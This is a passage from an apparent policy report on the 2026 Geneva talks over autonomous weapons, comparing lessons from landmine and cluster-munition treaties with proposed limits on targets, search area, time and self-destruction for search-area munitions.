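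At the conference in Geneva, which opened on 16 November, states adopted a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, but they did not agree to negotiate a treaty. The conference ran overnight past its scheduled last day and ended early on 21 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays a report by the *Guardian*.

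| Proposal | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Seven countries | Negotiate a protocol | 25 days, with a draft in 2027 |
| Schialer | Negotiate a protocol | 15 days a year, with a draft by 2028 |
| Mandate adopted in November | Elaborate an instrument by consensus | Until 2028 |

The *Guardian* attributes the outcome to Russian objections, while the headline of Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both the United States and Russia. Both governments had already opposed a treaty, and the consensus rule allowed either to block one alone.

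Agreeing to "negotiate a protocol" would have committed states to working on a binding text. An "instrument" could also be a political declaration or guidelines. The Group will recommend whether the document should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). Because the Group works by consensus, any state that opposes a treaty can block a recommendation for one.

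The new mandate is a small advance on the previous one. From 2024 to 2026 the Group could formulate only elements of an instrument, and now it is supposed to write the instrument itself. Austria had warned in September that another deliberative mandate would not settle the remaining disagreements. The new mandate sets no deadline that would force opponents of a treaty to choose between a binding text and none.

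### Which standards states will accept

Governments mostly kept clauses they could read as restating existing law, such as the ban on weapons whose effects users cannot limit. They removed several that would have ruled out attacks the law might otherwise allow. One of these, for example, would have restricted targets to objects that are military objectives by nature, which would prevent an attack on a requisitioned truck even when it is a lawful target. The broad characterisation of autonomous weapons was easier to accept because calling a weapon autonomous does not forbid its use.

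States also more readily accept controls that a person can exercise before launch. Some academics and campaigners have demanded that a person approve each target, but neither the December text nor Ireland's stricter proposal included this measure. The main dispute was over whether a person must be able to act on new information during the search.

Of the four cases, Case D is the most affected by the changes between December and September. An anti-radar munition over open sea could satisfy both texts if its user set sensible limits, and so could the anti-tank munition over an evacuated front line. In Case C the tanks are military objects, so the deleted restriction would not have protected the buses and tractors around them. Under both texts, whether that search is lawful depends on the rule on anticipating and limiting effects, and so on the dispute over how many false matches a commander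 may expect. In Case D, under the December text, states were not to use the weapon against people. Without that clause, a government could argue that a well-tested anti-personnel munition is acceptable if its effects are limited enough.

Some states may not accept even the surviving clauses as law. France and Portugal urged flexibility in September because the Group was not negotiating a treaty. Russia joined the consensus on the report and then opposed a binding mandate eleven weeks later. Its agreement to the words "control and human judgement" is therefore weak evidence that it would accept a rule that outsiders could use to judge its attacks.

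## Which limits on targets, area and time would work?

Like weapons that search an area for targets, mines strike without anyone choosing the individual target. For more than a century, states have tried to limit mines with rules that an engineer can test. The results suggest which limits on search-area weapons would protect civilians and which ones armies would evade or abandon.

### How earlier treaties turned principles into numbers

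Hague Convention VIII of 1907, as published by the U.S. Department of State, covers sea mines that explode on contact with a ship. An unanchored mine must become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid it stops controlling it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo must become harmless once it has missed. A Harpy without a data link leaves its user's control at launch, so a similar rule to the one for unanchored mines would limit its search to one hour instead of nine.

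The convention's other terms were weaker. It forbade navies to lay mines off an enemy port with the "sole object" of intercepting merchant ships, so a navy could get around the ban by naming a second purpose. States with older mines promised to convert them "as soon as possible". The most serious weakness was that the rules applied only if every country fighting in the war had joined. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal study, concludes that they have never strictly applied in any war since, although they influenced customary law. The rules also don't cover modern mines that detect a ship without touching it.

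Amended Protocol II, the CCW's protocol on land mines, is much more exact. Under the text in UNMAS's *Amended Protocol II* (1996), no more than 10% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. Hand-laid anti-personnel mines must meet the same standard unless they are inside a marked and fenced area that soldiers monitor to keep civilians out. Every anti-personnel mine must also give a metal detector as strong a signal as 8 grammes of iron.

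A manufacturer would need about 3,000 tests without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that no more than one mine in 1,000 survives. But the protocol requires two mechanisms, a self-destruct device and a component such as a battery that runs out. If they fail independently, it is enough to run 29 successful tests of a device that is allowed to fail 10% of the time and 299 of a backup that is allowed to fail 1% of the time. Designers who combine two simple safeguards can therefore show that a mine meets a strict limit with far fewer tests.

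The protocol is less strict on anti-vehicle mines, requiring scattered ones to have a self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism only "to the extent feasible". When states discussed stricter rules for anti-vehicle mines in 2006, a negotiating paper in the UNODA archive listed "active life" and detectability as the most controversial issues, and no new protocol followed. States could also postpone some requirements for older anti-personnel mines for up to nine years. Belarus invoked this clause in 2004, according to the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank.

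The ICRC recounts that most states soon decided technical limits were not enough for anti-personnel mines. The 1997 mine ban prohibits them however quickly they self-destruct. Amended Protocol II covers mines "primarily designed" to explode when a person approaches, which left room to argue that a mine had some other main purpose. The 1997 treaty closed that gap by dropping the word "primarily".

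The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans cluster munitions but exempts sensor-fused munitions that meet certain technical conditions, which weapons reviewers have to check. The Dublin Diplomatic Conference on Cluster Munitions' *draft Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) allows each munition at most nine submunitions, each of which must weigh more than four kilograms, seek a single object, and be able to destroy and deactivate itself. The final treaty kept all these conditions.

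An inspector could check most of the conditions by taking the weapon apart and weighing its submunitions. But the conditions don't specify how often the sensor must find the right object, so a submunition that reliably detects and destroys a single ambulance would satisfy them all. They also limit how many submunitions each shell may contain, but not how many shells an army may fire.

### What happened when states joined and left

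The mine ban seems to have reduced casualties. Its preamble, reproduced in the National Academies' *The Ottawa Convention and Amended Protocol II*, describes mines killing or maiming "hundreds of people every week". Landmine Monitor, a research project, counted at least 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants of war in 2025, or about 133 a week, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The preamble's figure is not a statistic, and many other things changed in those years, but the ICRC also reports a vast decrease in mine victims since 1997.

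The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine ban, and some of Russia's neighbours no longer accept being bound when Russia is not. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left, and Poland's withdrawal took effect last, in February 2026. *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026) describes Finland's plan to restart production at home. *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* (Zaghloul, 2026) reports that the million mines Finland plans to build will cost €100 million, or €100 each, and that production should begin in 2028.

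The Swedish Defence Research Agency's *Från umbärlig till nödvändig* attributes Finland's decision to leave the treaty mainly to a new assessment of Russian strategy and tactics after the experience of Ukraine. Other causes included political changes in Finland and the United States. The decision makes cooperation harder with Sweden, which is still in the treaty and interprets it strictly.

Ukraine remains a party but says it has "suspended" the treaty during the war. Global Rift reports that Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this. A state can withdraw with six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice expires, it must wait until the war ends. This clause stops a government from leaving legally when it most wants to, but it cannot stop the government from laying mines.

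The countries that left are still parties to Amended Protocol II. Finland's new mines will therefore have to be detectable, and those outside fenced and monitored areas will have to self-destruct. This is a good reason to write technical limits even for weapons that most states would rather ban.

The ICRC concludes instead that bans work best before armies field the weapon. It cites the 1868 declaration against certain exploding bullets and the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. Those bans may have succeeded partly because armies had little desire for the weapons. But armies want munitions that keep searching when jammed, so a ban on some of them would face pressures more like those on the mine ban.

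### Only objects that are military by nature

Limiting search-area weapons to tanks, warships, military radars and similar objects reduces the risk that a target stops being military between launch and strike. A munition could still misidentify a lorry as a tank, so this limit alone would not make Case C, with its civilian traffic, any safer.

The military disadvantage is moderate. An army could no longer send these weapons to look for requisitioned trucks, but it could attack them with munitions whose operators pick the target. Bridges and depots do not move, so attacking them requires no search. The army would mainly lose the ability to attack trucks in heavily jammed areas. The rule might also encourage an enemy to move soldiers in civilian vehicles, which would endanger other people who drive such vehicles.

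A government could evade the limit on target types by counting any green lorry as a military vehicle. A closed list of types would make this harder. A government could also approve a target profile for tanks and then lower the strike threshold until tractors matched, so the rule should cover what matches the profile in tests as well as the profile's label. Outsiders cannot read the profile, but they can record what a model of munition has hit. A record of forty burnt lorries and no tanks would suggest that someone had ignored the limit, though a single burnt bus may be a mistake.

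### No profiles that describe people

In August 2026 the ICRC proposed banning weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ban would also cover weapons triggered by any other profile that represents people. It would apply to weapons "designed or used" in this way, which avoids the old argument over a weapon's primary purpose.

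Such a ban would protect people whose status a profile cannot recognise, especially civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. The ICRC adds that police forces might adopt these weapons if armies develop them, and that armed groups might acquire or modify them.

This is the most damaging limit for an army that has too few soldiers and faces repeated infantry attacks. The military reasons that led Finland back to mines would also make munitions that search for and attack infantry attractive. But such an army could still use drones, including those controlled through fibre-optic cables, if an operator chooses each person to attack.

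The likely way to evade a ban on target profiles that represent people is to use profiles of things they carry or ride. A profile of a rifle or a mobile phone signal would probably count as representing a person under the ICRC's wording. A motorcycle is harder to classify because it is an object, but a strike on it would almost certainly kill its rider. A treaty could cover such cases by banning profiles of any object that normally exposes its user to the full force of the strike.

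Advertising would give outsiders some evidence, as it did for Bode and Watts's catalogue. Software from a wreck would be less conclusive than it might seem, because a munition that breaks off its attack when people are nearby has to recognise people, just as one that attacks them does. Investigators would need to find out what the software does after it detects someone.

### No civilians in the search area

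Keeping civilians out of the search area prevents more wrong strikes than any other limit, because it removes most of the objects the weapon could mistake for a target. In the earlier example, it lowered the share of wrong matches from 22% to 0.3%. It also protects people who would otherwise be near a real tank when the weapon strikes it.

For the same reason, the limit is a serious military disadvantage. Much of a modern war takes place around towns and on roads that civilians still use, and an enemy could shelter tanks there, although using civilians as a shield is unlawful.

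States would have to decide how free of civilians an area must be. The ICRC wants to restrict use to situations where civilians and civilian objects are not present. Earlier treaties used a looser test. Amended Protocol II restricts booby-traps in towns, villages and areas with a similar "concentration of civilians", and the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons uses the same term. Case C has two civilian vehicles per square kilometre, which might not count as a concentration even though the munition would make many mistakes there. The ICRC's test therefore suits a weapon that searches better, but read literally, it would bar Case A whenever a single merchant ship crossed the area.

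The easiest way to evade a rule that limits these weapons to areas without civilians is to announce an evacuation and treat everyone who stays as an enemy. The mine protocol prevents this by requiring a fence, signs and monitoring, but an army can fence only ground it holds. A search-area weapon usually flies over ground the enemy holds, so its user has to rely on recent surveillance to tell whether civilians remain. Outsiders can check this limit more easily than most other limits, because satellite images, witnesses and hospital records can show that people were still living in an area.

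### Caps on area, time and the number of strikes

Caps on targets, area and time limit how much harm one launch decision can cause and how far conditions can change before the strike. They do little to make any particular strike more likely to be right.

A time limit would weaken attacks on radars most. A Harpy can stay in the air for hours, so radar crews must either keep transmitting and risk a strike or keep their radars off. If a treaty allowed only one hour of searching, crews who saw a launch could switch off for an hour and then resume. The limit would least affect the search for tanks in Case B, since the munition usually finds them early or not at all. A single time limit for all attacks would therefore restrict the weapon most over the open sea, where civilians are in least danger.

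Each cap is easy to evade on its own. A commander limited to 5 square kilometres per munition could launch twenty over adjoining areas and cover 100. If the treaty capped time instead, a manufacturer could build a faster munition. The munition in the earlier example sweeps 50 square kilometres in an hour, but at four times the speed it would sweep 200. A limit on the number of strikes doesn't constrain a munition that can strike only once, unless the limit applies to the whole salvo. The caps would therefore have to cover all the munitions a commander launches for the same purpose, and limit area and time together.

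Outsiders can verify physical limits more easily than settings. An inspector can measure the size of a battery or fuel tank, which determines how long the weapon can fly. But many munitions have both a supervised and an autonomous mode, and a long flight doesn't reduce human control if an operator picks the target. Limiting flight time would also restrict some of the weapons that keep people in control.

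### No change to the mission by the weapon itself

Software should not be able to enlarge the search area, add target types or reset the timer after a person has assessed the attack. A limit on area does little if the munition can extend its own search when it finds nothing. This rule matters most for swarms, whose members may reassign areas among themselves.

The rule would prevent a munition from following tanks that drive out of its search area. An operator with a working link can authorise it to follow them, but if the link is jammed, the tanks escape. That loss is modest compared with the risk of sending a munition into a district that nobody has checked.

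Commanders could evade the rule by putting every possible change into the original plan. An instruction to search ten villages in turn until tanks appear involves no change to the mission, yet it lets software determine how far the attack extends. To prevent this, the rule should treat all ten villages as the search area and require the commander to assess each one before launch.

Outsiders cannot see such a change happen, so investigators would depend on records. Amended Protocol II offers a model. When an army scatters mines, it must record their estimated location and area, their number and types, when it laid them and when they will self-destruct. After the fighting, the parties give each other and the UN Secretary-General information about mines in areas they no longer control. A similar rule could require armed forces to keep a sealed record of each mission's area, profile, software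 version and timer. A government could falsify the record, but data from an unexploded munition might reveal the falsification.

### Deactivation and self-destruction

A munition that finds no target may keep searching after its information is out of date, or fall to the ground unexploded. A self-destruct timer ends the search, and a backup that drains the battery makes a dud less dangerous. Neither prevents a wrong strike before the timer runs out, so they are a poor substitute for a person who can deactivate the weapon.

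The rule would impose only a small burden because many loitering munitions already self-destruct. The army would lose a munition it might have recovered, and a radio link for deactivation could reveal the operator's position. States could evade the rule by setting a very long timer or using a qualifier such as "to the extent feasible", as they did for anti-vehicle mines.

This limit is the easiest to verify, because inspectors can test a sample of munitions and clearance teams can count duds. A treaty could model its rule on the mine standard and require, for example, that no more than one munition in 1,000 can still strike an hour after its search should have ended.

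### Fixed caps or a duty to justify each search?

Fixed numbers are clear, and engineers can build them into planning software. A tired commander cannot reinterpret them, and an investigator can establish a violation by finding a three-hour timer where the cap is one hour. A duty to justify each search can better reflect the circumstances, but it leaves the same armed force to set the limit and judge whether it was reasonable. Such a duty can mean little. Apart from its one-hour rule, the Hague Convention asked states to "do their utmost" to make anchored mines harmless within a limited time, which it did not specify.

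But a fixed cap can also lead people to assume that anything within it is acceptable. A one-hour search meets a one-hour cap in both Case B and Case C, although its share of wrong matches is about 80 times as high in Case C.

One alternative is to cap the expected number of false matches and let this determine the time:

*longest search = permitted false matches ÷ (civilian objects passed per hour × false-match rate)*

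Suppose the limit is 0.01, or one false match in every hundred missions, and that in Case A the anti-radar munition passes three merchant ships an hour and mistakes one in 1,000 for a warship. These figures are invented, and those for Cases B and C come from the earlier example.

| Mission | Civilian objects passed per hour | False-match rate | Longest search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: open sea | 3 | 0.1% | 3 hours 20 minutes |
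| Case B: evacuated front | 1 | 1% | 1 hour |
| Case C: civilian traffic | 100 | 1% | 36 seconds |

The single limit allows a useful search in Cases A and B and in effect forbids one in Case C. But it depends on estimates that a commander may want to be low. In Case C, entering a false-match rate of 0.1% extends the permitted search from 36 seconds to six minutes. The limit also does not account for people standing beside a real tank, so it could not replace the proportionality assessment.

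The best rule would combine a fixed cap with a duty to justify each search. The mine protocol already does something similar by allowing longer-lived mines only inside fenced and monitored areas. It makes an exception of up to 72 hours for certain mines that throw fragments in one direction, if they are next to the unit that laid them and soldiers keep civilians away.

A treaty on search-area weapons could likewise set a low default cap on time and area over land. Armed forces could exceed it only under listed conditions, such as open sea or continuous surveillance of the whole search area. Even below the cap, the commander would have to record the expected targets, the age of the information, the test results for similar surroundings and the reason for the chosen time. Outsiders could check whether forces stayed within the cap, and having to give written reasons would stop a commander from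 treating the cap as permission for Case C.

### Three packages compared

The ICRC's package would ban weapons that users cannot understand, predict and explain, and weapons that target people. It would restrict all others to objects that are military by nature and to places without civilians. It would also limit the area they cover, how long they operate and how many strikes they make, but it gives no figures.

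Campaigners favour a two-tier model of bans and positive duties. Human Rights Watch wants to ban systems that target people and systems that inherently lack meaningful human control, and to regulate the rest. In *Key comments on the current CCW GGE ‘rolling text’ on autonomous weapons*, Minor and Moyes (2025) explain Article 36's version, which includes limits on target types, area, duration and scale, and forbids changes to a system without meaningful human control. Minor and Moyes also want users to have a clear duty to understand the weapon and its likely effects where they use it.

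The third view is that existing law and national policy are enough. Jurist reports that at the November conference the United States favoured voluntary norms and Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons. American policy limits area and time, but the government sets those limits and decides on any exceptions itself.

| | ICRC | Campaigners' two-tier model | Existing law and national policy |
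|---|---|---|---|
| Bans | Unpredictable weapons and those that target people | Weapons that target people or inherently lack meaningful human control | Only those in existing law |
| Civilians in the area | Must be absent | Users must understand and limit the effects | Ordinary targeting rules |
| Case A: warship radars at sea | Allowed if the area is clear of merchant ships | Allowed within limits on area and time | Allowed |
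| Case B: tanks on an evacuated front | Allowed if the profile is predictable and explainable | Allowed if the user understands how the profile behaves there | Allowed after a weapons review |
| Case C: tanks among civilian traffic | Barred | Barred unless tests show very few false matches in such traffic | Depends on the commander's reading of the law |
| Case D: people in a town | Banned | Banned | No specific ban, though the attack should fail the distinction rule |

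Case B could fail the ICRC's first ban, which covers unpredictable weapons. The ICRC names weapons that incorporate machine learning as likely examples, so a munition with a learned classifier might fail even if one with a simple radar profile passed. Banning the munition with the classifier would be too strict if engineers had frozen its software and tested it thoroughly in surroundings similar to those where it would be used.

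The packages differ most over Case C. The ICRC's rule is the easiest to apply because the commander only has to ask whether civilians are there. The campaigners' model is more flexible, since it could allow the search if the profile improved enough, but it requires test data that governments keep secret. Under national policy, outsiders would learn only after a strike how a commander had interpreted the law.

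The principle of distinction already counts against Case D, but a ban would apply before any attack, to the company that builds the munition and the state that buys it. If an army doesn't have the weapon, it can't make an exception when it is desperate and use it on a particular town.

Defenders of national policy can fairly cite Finland when they argue that a strict treaty Russia refuses to join may bind only the states least likely to abuse the weapon, and that some of those states may later leave. The CCW offers one way to negotiate without consensus. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a state can propose a protocol under Article 8 of the convention, and if at least 65 parties agree, a conference open to all states must follow. Countries that oppose a treaty could still refuse to join any resulting agreement.
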